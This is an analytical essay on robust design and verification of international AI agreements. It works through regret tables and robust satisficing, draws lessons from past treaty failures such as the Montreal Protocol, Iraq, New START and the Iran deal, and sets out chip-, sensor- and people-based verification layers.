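Most of the water agency's improvement came from planning to change course. Adaptive pathways apply this idea to a whole sequence of policies. In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) start from the fact that any policy may reach a tipping point, where changing conditions stop it from meeting its goals. Planners map the routes from one policy to the next, often in the style of a metro map, and choose signals that show when to switch. In an example from Auckland Council, planners switch to another pathway when rising seas make floods more frequent than an agreed level, before serious damage occurs.

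Kalra and colleagues describe a plan for the Thames Estuary floodplain, which has 1.25 million people and about £200 billion of property. Planners combined measures such as higher river walls, new barriers and flood storage into packages that can cope with different rises in water level. They can start with one package and move to another if the sea rises faster than expected. They review the strategy every five to ten years and can bring decisions forward or delay them.

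A trigger must leave enough time to act, which is harder to ensure with AI than with sea-level rise. Suppose inspectors can find sites with at least 10,000 chips but not smaller ones, and the parties would need two years to replace their chip rules. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous system falls threefold each year, it falls ninefold in those two years, so the trigger must go off while such a system still needs at least 90,000 chips. Even then, an invention that saved as much computing power as the transformer did (7.2-fold) would immediately cut the number from 90,000 to 12,500, leaving the parties less than three months before it fell below 10,000.

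Sarma and colleagues warn against letting indicators set off automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their significance when a system reaches them. Sarma and colleagues would instead use indicators to prompt governments to reassess their plans, for example when AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own or when more than half of AI research is automated.

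If a treaty's trigger only starts a reassessment, a party that benefits from the current rules can drag out the talks. An automatic trigger avoids this delay, but a false alarm could then end a restriction that was working. The parties could reduce both risks by agreeing on a fallback rule that applies temporarily while they talk.

Uncertainty about where danger begins can also undermine cooperation. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which players share the cost of preventing a catastrophe. When they don't know where the threshold lies, each expects less of the others, and contributions collapse even though all the players would prefer to cooperate. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for how they would respond to given scenarios. They could also post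 bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. Participants would then know more about how the others would respond, even if they still disagreed about the danger.

### A regret table for an AI agreement

Regret is the gap between what a strategy achieves in a given future and what the best available strategy would have achieved there. The table below compares three strategies for a state. The scores are invented for illustration, and higher is better.

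| Strategy | Chips stay necessary and rivals comply | Chips stop mattering | A rival cheats | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 4 (regret 6) | 5 (regret 1) | 6 (regret 0) | 6 |
| Treaty resting on chip counts | 10 (regret 0) | 2 (regret 4) | 1 (regret 5) | 5 |
| Layered package | 8 (regret 2) | 6 (regret 0) | 5 (regret 1) | 2 |

The treaty does best when its assumptions hold, and badly otherwise. When they hold, the layered package scores two points less than the treaty because its extra layers require money and effort, but in no future is it more than two points behind the best choice. A state that wanted to minimize its largest possible regret would choose the package.

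Researchers have used regret in the same way to compare real policies. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes a 2000 study in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions. The combination was preferable when there was at least a moderate chance both of severe climate damage and of an economy in which, for example, people learn about new technologies by adopting them.

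Expected value can give a different answer from regret. Suppose the first future has probability p and the other two are equally likely. The treaty's expected score is then 10p + 1.5(1 − p), and the package's is 8p + 5.5(1 − p). The treaty's is higher only when p is above two-thirds. If the first future has a 50% chance, the package leads by 6.75 to 5.75. At 80%, the treaty leads by 8.3 to 7.5.

Parties choose layering because they are uncertain about the future, and it can be the wrong choice. A state with good evidence that chips will stay necessary and rivals will comply should prefer the simpler treaty. The greater the drawbacks of the extra layers, the less confident the state needs to be. If the layers lower the score in the first future by three points instead of two, the treaty is the better choice once p exceeds 57%.

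The table also shows how states with different beliefs might agree. A state that puts p at 80% prefers the treaty, and one that puts it at 40% prefers the package, but both prefer the package to racing. Racing has the highest expected score only for a state fairly sure its rival will cheat. On these scores, racing never beats the package if the chance of cheating is below 50%, and always does if it is above 80%.

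### Robustness or expected value?

The developers of Robust Decision Making favour robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that gives a good enough result across the widest range of futures. Another version of the rule considers the range of probability estimates that the evidence allows, rather than the range of futures. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether either version is a serious rival to maximising expected value. Supporters of both approaches accept expected value as the right guide when the probabilities are well known, but they disagree about what to do when the evidence is poor. For climate policy, the philosopher John Broome advises making the best estimates one can and still maximising expected value.

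The main argument for robustness is that the option that is best under a party's best guess may be terrible under other estimates that the evidence does not rule out. In the table, a state whose best guess for p is 70% would choose the treaty, for an expected gain of 0.2 points over the package. If its evidence fit 40% equally well, it would be risking an expected loss of 1.6 points to gain 0.2.

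One objection to robust satisficing is that it relies on hidden probabilities. Saying that an option works in "more" futures requires counting them, and counting each future equally has the same effect as treating them all as equally likely. An analyst who split "a rival cheats" into five kinds of cheating would give cheating five times the weight. Mogensen and Thorstad find this objection hard to escape when the rule is based on counting futures, because exactly one future will happen.

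Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer for the version that counts probability estimates. When the evidence is vague, perhaps no single estimate is correct and a reasonable belief is just as vague. Weighting the estimates would then only measure how widely they support an option. If one of the estimates were correct, weighting them would produce a single probability after all. For example, someone who thought 40% and 80% equally likely to be correct would in effect believe 60%. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people their answer will persuade, partly because researchers in the field often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist.

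They also explain why an option should be good enough in many cases, rather than the best in as many as possible, by treating each probability estimate as a voter. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If someone splits the combined policy into two versions with different subsidies, each version may get 30%, and the tax alone wins with 40%. If voters can instead approve of every option they find good enough, most supporters of one version will also approve of the other, so the split does no harm. This matters for treaties because negotiators can divide any proposal into as many versions as they like.

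Regret has a similar weakness because it depends on which options are listed. Suppose someone adds a reckless crash programme that scores 0 in the first two futures and 12 if a rival cheats. Its largest regret is 10, but it raises the best possible score in that third future from 6 to 12. The package's largest regret then rises from 2 to 7, while racing's stays at 6. Adding an option that nobody would choose has moved racing from last place to first.

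Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold for what counts as good enough. If the threshold is 5, the package passes in all three futures, racing in two and the treaty in one, whatever other options are on the list. They add that an unavoidable catastrophe is still a catastrophe, even though regret would be small. This makes a fixed threshold better suited to extinction risks. But the parties still have to choose the threshold, and if they set it at 7, the package and the treaty each pass in only one future.

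Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm conclusion. They think other voting methods might be better than approval voting, and they note that nobody has yet seen the long-run results of decisions made by robust satisficing. AI negotiators would probably be safest using the method to find out where each strategy fails, since they can do that without accepting robust satisficing as a decision rule.

### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

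Parties that disagree about the future may also disagree about why they want an agreement. Sunstein (1995) observes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on the underlying principle. When an abstract question divides them, they move to a more specific one.

Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. Some researchers are concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and others with much more capable future systems. The paper aims to get both groups to support the same measures. Both might support limits on military AI or on AI-generated disinformation, for example. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent.

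Governments could do the same, although rival states have more reason to deceive each other than researchers do. One government might accept inspections of large data centres because it fears losing control of AI, and another because it fears its rival's army, without either having to persuade the other.

Stix and Maas also describe three limits. The agreement may be brittle because the parties have not worked out when their reasons would support different actions. As a stopgap, it may cut short a discussion that would have produced a better policy. If the parties draft it carelessly, they may agree only on a vague principle, such as that developers should ensure responsible AI. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that agreement on abstractions such as freedom of speech is crucial to making constitutions. Such agreement is less useful in a treaty,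 where inspectors need to know what to count.

Such agreements can be brittle. Suppose two governments support a treaty for the same single reason, and that reason has a 10% chance of disappearing, so the treaty has a 10% chance of losing its support. If each government instead has a different reason, and each reason independently has a 10% chance of disappearing, the risk rises to 19%, because the treaty fails when either government leaves. If both governments hold both reasons, and either reason is enough to keep them in, the risk falls to 1%. Different reasons make an agreement easier to reach, but they make it last longer only if each government has more than one reason to stay.

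### Robustness in recent AI policy work

Several papers from 2026 recommend making AI policy robust to different futures. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes that public institutions design rules that remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its current rate or speeds up. Sarma and colleagues identify investments that help in almost any future, including technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination. They distinguish these from policies that make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements, which assume that powerful AI is close.

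Sarma and colleagues also take seriously the harm that excessive preparation can do. Badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors and discourage useful research, and both harms are hard to measure. They warn that pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending on precaution. On the shortest timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time.

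The most direct application of Robust Decision Making to AI is *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The researchers criticise governments for ranking risks by likelihood and preparing for the highest-ranked ones. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, for example, but the government did not prepare for a disease that people without symptoms could spread. The researchers instead assembled 28 AI scenarios, as varied as possible, covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They then rated how much each of 13 government capabilities would help in each scenario.

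They next ranked the capabilities under five decision rules. One favoured capabilities that help without serious side effects, and another was based only on the worst cases. Most of the rules gave nearly the same order, with joint international action and the ability to mobilise institutions near the top. If that result holds up, a government could start developing these capabilities before deciding how much risk to accept.

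The evidence is weak so far. The research team did the ratings itself, rated each capability at most twice and covered only 13 of the 65 on its list. Four of the five rules also require the same minimum level of effectiveness, so they agree partly because of their design. The fifth counts only capabilities that would change the course of a crisis, and it produced a different ranking. Mobilising institutions met that standard in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use met it in 32%. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the scenarios unweighted is not neutral, because the choice of scenarios then acts as the weighting.

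One of their findings counts against layering. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government that lacked any one of them would fail to contain the crisis. Measures that are all necessary form a single layer, however many there are. If each had a 95% chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only 54% of the time.

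## What happened to earlier treaties when one of their assumptions failed?

Regret tables and scenario ratings rest on invented or estimated numbers, but past treaties offer real failures to study. In each of the five cases below, a belief that the negotiators relied on turned out to be false, and some layers kept working while others stopped. Under the Montreal Protocol and in Iraq, the problem was secret production. With the nuclear test ban, New START and the Iran nuclear deal, governments openly refused to join, carry out or stay in the agreement.

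### The Montreal Protocol and unreported CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by phasing out the chemicals that destroy it, and its parties agreed to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2010. Each government reports its country's production to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. The treaty has no inspectors, so it relies on the assumption that these reports are complete. Scientists separately measure the chemicals in the air at research stations around the world.

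From 2006, governments reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. Emissions should then have fallen as old foam leaked less of the gas each year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that annual emissions held steady at about 54,000 tonnes from 2002 to 2012, then rose by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, to an average of 67,000 tonnes in 2014–2016.

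The researchers had inferred new emissions from a slower fall in the concentration of CFC-11, but the gas could also have been breaking down more slowly high in the atmosphere, so they looked for other evidence. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres, which grows when northern countries emit more, had widened by half. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had begun to rise and fall with those of industrial chemicals from eastern Asia, which they had not done before 2013. Simulations with constant emissions could not reproduce the wider gap between the hemispheres, although changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the estimated rise in emissions.

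Old foam was an unlikely source of the emissions, because if the reported production figures were right, the share of stored CFC-11 that escaped each year would have had to double in 15 years. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making the gas without reporting it.

Nobody could identify a factory from air samples taken in Hawaii. But within two months, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published evidence in *Blowing It* (2018) that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11 to make foam. According to the report, talks with company executives showed that the practice was common across the industry. Laboratory tests later found CFC-11 in samples of the companies' foam.

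In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used data from stations in South Korea and Japan to narrow down where the emissions came from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That explained at least 40–60% of the global rise. The researchers could not trace the rest because too few stations operate near other possible sources.

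The air samples measured how much gas was escaping but not who made it. The investigators could name companies, but they had a small sample and, as campaigners, an interest in finding a scandal. Because the two methods had different weaknesses, the fact that their results matched was more convincing than either result alone.

China's government announced tougher enforcement and inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the fall, though the true share could easily be 30 percentage points higher or lower. The inspections found very little production, so nobody knows exactly what stopped or where.

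The illegal production went undetected for more than five years, during which it may have amounted to between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year. Much of it went into new foam, which now holds an extra 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes that will leak for years.

A second assumption behind the treaty has failed. The negotiators exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because they believed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical loss at 3.6% and reports that this use has grown. Without new measures, the leaks could delay the recovery of the ozone layer by about seven years. These leaks break no rule, so better monitoring cannot solve the problem unless the parties also change the treaty.

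The parties have not closed the gaps in monitoring either. When they met in Kigali in November 2026, they discussed adding monitoring stations in regions that have few, particularly in the Global South. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on arrangements for the host countries and adopted no decision. They also postponed a decision on illegal trade. Reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, still do not match the levels scientists measure in the air.

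### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969, promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the IAEA. The inspectors compared Iraq's uranium with its declarations, but they normally went only to places on the government's own list, so the inspections depended on that list being complete. They could catch a government that took material from a declared site, but not one that built a secret programme elsewhere.

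During the 1980s, Iraq built a secret nuclear programme. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors visited regularly, in buildings that were not on their list. Iraqi engineers enriched uranium with giant electromagnets, a method that American scientists had used in the 1940s and then dropped as inefficient. Export controls and foreign intelligence, two other layers of protection, concentrated on more modern methods and also missed most of this work.

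Inspectors exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme only after the country's defeat in the 1991 war, when the United Nations Security Council gave them the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. That June, a defector and American satellite images helped them find the programme's electromagnets. The inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

Saddam Hussein's son-in-law also defected in 1995, which led Iraq to hand over many more documents. Iraq then admitted that after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had also started a crash programme to make a bomb from its declared reactor fuel. The inspections had therefore given less protection than they seemed to, even at the sites they covered.

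The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a state can add to its existing inspection agreement. A state that adds it must declare much more, including nuclear research, uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and can take dust samples that may contain traces of secret work.

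The agency also uses more kinds of information than it did in the 1980s. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how it compares a state's own reports with the data inspectors collect and with other information, including public sources and information from other states. Krawec credits this cross-checking with making the system work. One database gathers news reports, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. To hide a weapons programme, a government would now have to keep its declarations consistent with its imports, its scientists' publications and whatever other governments know.

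Additional Protocols are still voluntary. About 140 states have one in force. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it.

Iraq also shows that governments can act on a false alarm even when inspections work. In 2002 and 2003, the American and British governments insisted that Iraq had restarted its weapons programmes. IAEA inspectors returned, found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and discovered that documents about a supposed uranium purchase from Niger were forged. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

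### A test ban that never entered into force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and the negotiators assumed that all 44 eventually would. Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force because nine of those ratifications are missing. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed the treaty, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify it. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

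The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring network is working. The signatories set up a preparatory commission to build the network in advance, and they have paid for it ever since. More than 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories are operating. The network detects vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans, low-frequency sound in the air, and airborne radioactive particles and gases.

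When North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006, seismic stations detected and located the explosion, although it was small and the network was unfinished. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with the test, which supported the conclusion that the explosion was nuclear. The network also detected all five of North Korea's later tests.

North Korea was also the only state known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and the end of 2025. The other nuclear powers kept to voluntary moratoriums, so most of the restraint the treaty was supposed to impose exists without it. It is hard to say how much credit the treaty deserves. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests by 1992 and has powerful computer simulations, so it had little technical need for more. The network may still have helped by assuring each government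 that the others were not secretly testing large weapons.

The failure to ratify removed one layer of the treaty, on-site inspections, which can begin only when the treaty is in force. In February 2026, an American official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffling the explosion to hide it. China denied this, and the head of the treaty organisation said that its monitoring network had found no event consistent with a nuclear test that day. But the network is built to detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so it could have missed a smaller one. Inspectors might have settled the dispute by searching the site.

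The accusation came at a bad time for the moratorium, because President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A government that believes its rivals are already testing has less reason to refrain.

### New START and the loss of consent

New START came into force in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Three layers of verification depended on cooperation. The two countries exchanged data on their forces twice a year, notified each other when they moved or changed weapons, and each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. By early 2023, they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections. A fourth layer was national technical means, mainly satellites, which each side used without the other's help.

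The cooperative layers could withstand some problems, but not a political break. When the Covid-19 pandemic stopped the inspections in March 2020, the data exchanges and notifications continued for almost three years. In August 2022, as its relations with the United States collapsed over the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to resume inspections. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation, which stopped Russia's data and notifications too, and the United States then withheld its own. All three layers relied on both governments' consent, so the political break was a common cause of failure.

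Some restraint and monitoring survived for a while. Russia said it would stay within the limits and still announced missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, and satellites still observed missile silos, submarines and bombers. But satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, which New START inspectors used to check on site. In a report on 2024, the American government could say only that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year.

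New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its terms allowed one five-year extension, which the parties had used in 2021. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, note that the expiry left the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. They mention reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while discussing a new agreement.

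Those six months ended without an agreement. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the limits in place, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply.

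Even satellite monitoring lost some protection when New START expired. The treaty had prohibited each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, which include satellites, or hiding weapons from them. A verification layer that doesn't need the other side's consent can still work better when that side has agreed not to obstruct it.

### The Iran nuclear deal and a party that left

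In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% suited to weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms. The American government estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal.

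The verification was unusually strong. Inspectors monitored Iran's uranium from the mine onwards and watched the workshops that made parts for its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A secret enrichment plant would therefore have needed a secret supply of both uranium and machines. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. If Iran cheated, any of the other parties could bring back United Nations sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto this.

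All of these measures addressed the danger that Iran would cheat. The inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. In May 2018, the United States withdrew and restored its sanctions because President Trump considered the deal too weak and too short. The withdrawal disproved the assumption that every party would want to stay.

Three of the remaining parties, Britain, France and Germany, tried to add a layer after the assumption had failed. In 2019 they founded a company to let European firms trade with Iran without using American banks. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before they closed it in 2023. Most firms with business in the United States would not risk American penalties, whichever bank handled the payment, so the new channel still depended on the United States tolerating trade with Iran, which it no longer did.

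Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then began exceeding them. In 2021, it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and started enriching uranium to 60%. The deal's provision for restoring UN sanctions did not prevent this. When the United States tried to use it in 2020, most of the Security Council replied that the United States had given up that right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered the sanctions' return in 2025, but by then Iran was far beyond the limits.

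One layer kept working for seven years after the United States withdrew from the 2015 deal. Iran was still a member of the NPT, so it had to admit inspectors to its declared sites with or without the deal. The inspectors saw less than before, but in June 2025 they could still estimate that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

War then damaged this layer as well. Israel, joined by the United States, attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war began on 28 February 2026. A news agency report carried by Al-Monitor, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), states that the 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025, and they have never seen the remaining plant,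 at Isfahan, which Iran declared to the IAEA that year. The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium but left other countries knowing less about what Iran still has.

Iran and Western governments blame each other. At a meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the break in monitoring confuses cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster PressTV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher,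 2026) describes the conflict as a frozen war, with rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz.

### Concealment and loss of political will

| Agreement | Assumption that failed | Layers that stopped or missed the problem | Layers that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Governments report all production | National reports | Air measurements, field investigation |
| Inspections in Iraq | Iraq has declared all its nuclear sites | Inspections, export controls, most intelligence | None until 1991, then defectors, satellites and wider access |
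| Test ban | All 44 named states will ratify | Legal ban, on-site inspections | Monitoring network, voluntary moratoriums |
| New START | Both governments keep consenting | Data exchange, notifications, inspections | Satellites, launch notices under another agreement |
| Iran deal | Every party stays in | Limits on enrichment, extra inspections | Inspections under the NPT, until the 2025 war |

Technical diversity was most useful against concealment. A Chinese foam maker could keep CFC-11 out of the official figures, but air measurements in South Korea still detected it. Inspectors who relied on Iraq's own list missed its secret programme, and found it once they could combine wide access with satellite images and defectors' reports. Having several layers was not enough, since export controls and intelligence had also missed Iraq's electromagnets.

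Monitoring did much less to protect treaties against a loss of political will. The United States announced that it was leaving the Iran deal, and Russia announced that it was suspending New START, so better instruments were not needed to detect either decision. Satellites could still give each side some information about the other's weapons afterwards, but they could not limit those weapons.

Detection also helps only if somebody acts on it. Emissions of CFC-11 fell soon after the discovery because China wanted to stay in the Montreal Protocol and had the power to act against the companies. If the Chinese government had ignored Montzka and colleagues' accurate measurements, the emissions would probably have continued. The protection a verification layer gives therefore depends partly on political will.

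Measures with a separate legal basis had some protection when an agreement failed politically. NPT inspections continued after the American withdrawal from the Iran deal, the 1988 agreement on missile launches continued after Russia suspended New START, and the test-ban network has operated without the treaty being in force. The network also has other uses, such as tsunami warnings, so a government that cares little about the test ban can still have a reason to support it. New START's data exchanges, notifications and inspections were more fragile because they all belonged to one treaty, which one government could suspend in a single decision.

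Separate agreements can still share a cause of failure. NPT inspections in Iran continued through seven years of broken promises, but inspectors lost access to the most important sites within days of the first air strikes.

### How far five cases can be trusted

Five cases are too few to estimate how often layers fail together, and they were chosen with hindsight, so they are not a fair sample. The list includes only discovered violations. If a government hid a programme from every layer, the case would be missing, and technical diversity would look more effective than it is. The list also leaves out agreements whose assumptions held, so it cannot be used to estimate how often extra layers were unnecessary.

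Concealment and loss of political will are also hard to separate. Iraq's leaders hid their programme because they did not intend to keep their promise, so one could count Iraq as a failure of will that inspectors discovered late. It is also impossible to test how an agreement would have fared without a given layer. With weaker inspections, the Iran deal might have collapsed sooner, or in exactly the same way.

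The physical differences between AI and what these treaties controlled matter even more. CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for more than 50 years, a nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, and enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find long afterwards. A training run uses electricity and gives off heat while it lasts, but the finished model is a file that someone can copy without leaving a comparable trace.

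AI also changes faster. Scientists needed more than five years to expose the new CFC-11 production, and the chemistry of the gas stayed the same in that time. If the computing needed for an AI system keeps falling threefold a year, a system that needed 10,000 chips when cheating began would need about 40 if exposing it took five years.

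## Could an AI agreement be verified in several independent ways?

Since AI training leaves few physical traces, inspectors would have to get most of their evidence from the chips and the people who run them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification that could provide this evidence in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. They call the layers "largely independent". The layers do collect evidence in different ways, but most of them need the cooperation of the inspected government, and all six become weaker if dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips.

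### Four things to check

Each party to an agreement would first declare its large groups of AI chips and what it used them for. The rules could cover any measurable property of AI models, data or code. For example, developers might have to test each new frontier model for its ability to help people make weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. Inspectors then have four subgoals:

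1. Check that declared work is what the party says it is.
2. Check that declared work follows the rules, for instance that a model passes the required tests.
3. Check that declared data centres do no other large-scale work.
4. Check that the party has no hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, large enough for a violation.

A government that wants to cheat will look for the kind of violation that inspectors are worst at detecting, so the system is only about as effective as its weakest part. Suppose three independent layers each miss 30% of false declarations and 60% of hidden data centres. Together they miss 2.7% of false declarations but 21.6% of hidden data centres, so a government that knew this would build a hidden data centre.

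Baker and colleagues build each layer from similar mechanisms, one for each subgoal, so that a complete layer could verify an agreement by itself. They list 15 other mechanisms, including satellite images, financial audits and cameras, that are too limited or too easy to evade to form a layer. These can still help, because evading them takes money and people, which leaves more for the six main layers to detect.

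One false declaration can show how the layers differ. Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips for three months and declares that it used them only to answer questions from users of an existing chatbot. In fact, it used them for half that time to train a new model larger than the treaty allows.

### Three layers that watch the chips

Security features in the chips would give the most detailed evidence. Many AI chips already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Some also have Confidential Computing, which lets two parties feed secret data into a program they have both approved and see only the agreed result. With stronger versions of these features, each chip could sign certificates stating which model, code and data it had worked on. The company's certificates would show the weeks of training it never declared.

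This layer assumes that nobody has tampered with the chips or their design. That is a strong assumption when the company under inspection controls the building and inspectors may not trust the chips' designer. Britain's AI Security Institute has used existing chip features in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a determined state. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and a rival's features in 2024. Designers usually can't fix a flaw in hardware after selling it. Replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

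Network taps avoid some of this difficulty because they are separate devices. They would copy a random sample of the data sent between chips, and inspectors would compare it with what the declared work should produce. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions, so the company's traffic would not match its declaration. Inspectors could design the taps for security from the start and add some versions to existing chips. This layer works only if the host lets the devices in, both sides trust them, and the data is unencrypted or comes with a key. The strongest taps would capture all data passing between chips, but manufacturers would first have to redesign the hardware around the chips.

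Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as electric current, temperature and electromagnetic fields. Inspectors would use them to estimate how much work the chips did, then check whether the declarations account for it. In the example, answering the chatbot's users would account for only about half of the work. Inspectors would also re-run random parts of the declared work on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have secured, to check whether the declarations are true.

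To use the sensors, inspectors must be able to calculate how much power a given job should use, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. Small errors could also hide a modest violation. Putting a sensor on every chip would keep the errors down but require millions of devices, while using one for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

### Three layers that rely on people

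Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. The list of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 has 287 names, not counting staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computers. Meta's list for Llama 3 has 529, and Google DeepMind's for Gemini has 1,254. None of these lists includes everyone who built or maintained the data centres.

A whistleblower programme would let employees read parts of their employer's declaration in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. It could also offer anonymity and rewards. An engineer who had worked on the secret training run would see the company's claim about the chatbot and could report that it was false. This assumes enough people know the truth and at least one is willing to tell it. Governments could set up such a programme quickly, but it might do little against a small, carefully chosen team.

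Interviews can reveal a violation even if nobody wants to report it. Inspectors might ask several employees separately what the chips were used for in April and get contradictory answers. This layer depends on inspectors being able to reach the right people and on those people struggling to lie consistently. Like whistleblowing, it needs no new technology. Better lie detectors would make it more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

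National intelligence agencies could recruit sources, break into computers or intercept messages, such as one in which the company reports progress on the new model to a ministry. Intelligence gathering is the only one of the six layers that can work entirely without the host's cooperation, and the large powers can already do it. It is unclear how well it would work against a secret AI project. Other governments would also struggle to check the evidence, a serious weakness given the forged documents about uranium from Niger before the Iraq war. Smaller states would probably have to rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

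The layers that rely on people can also protect the technical ones. Someone who wanted to tamper with chips or sensors would need engineers to help, and any of those engineers could reveal the tampering. Because an attack on one layer would give another layer more to detect, the layers are safer together than they would be if they were fully independent.

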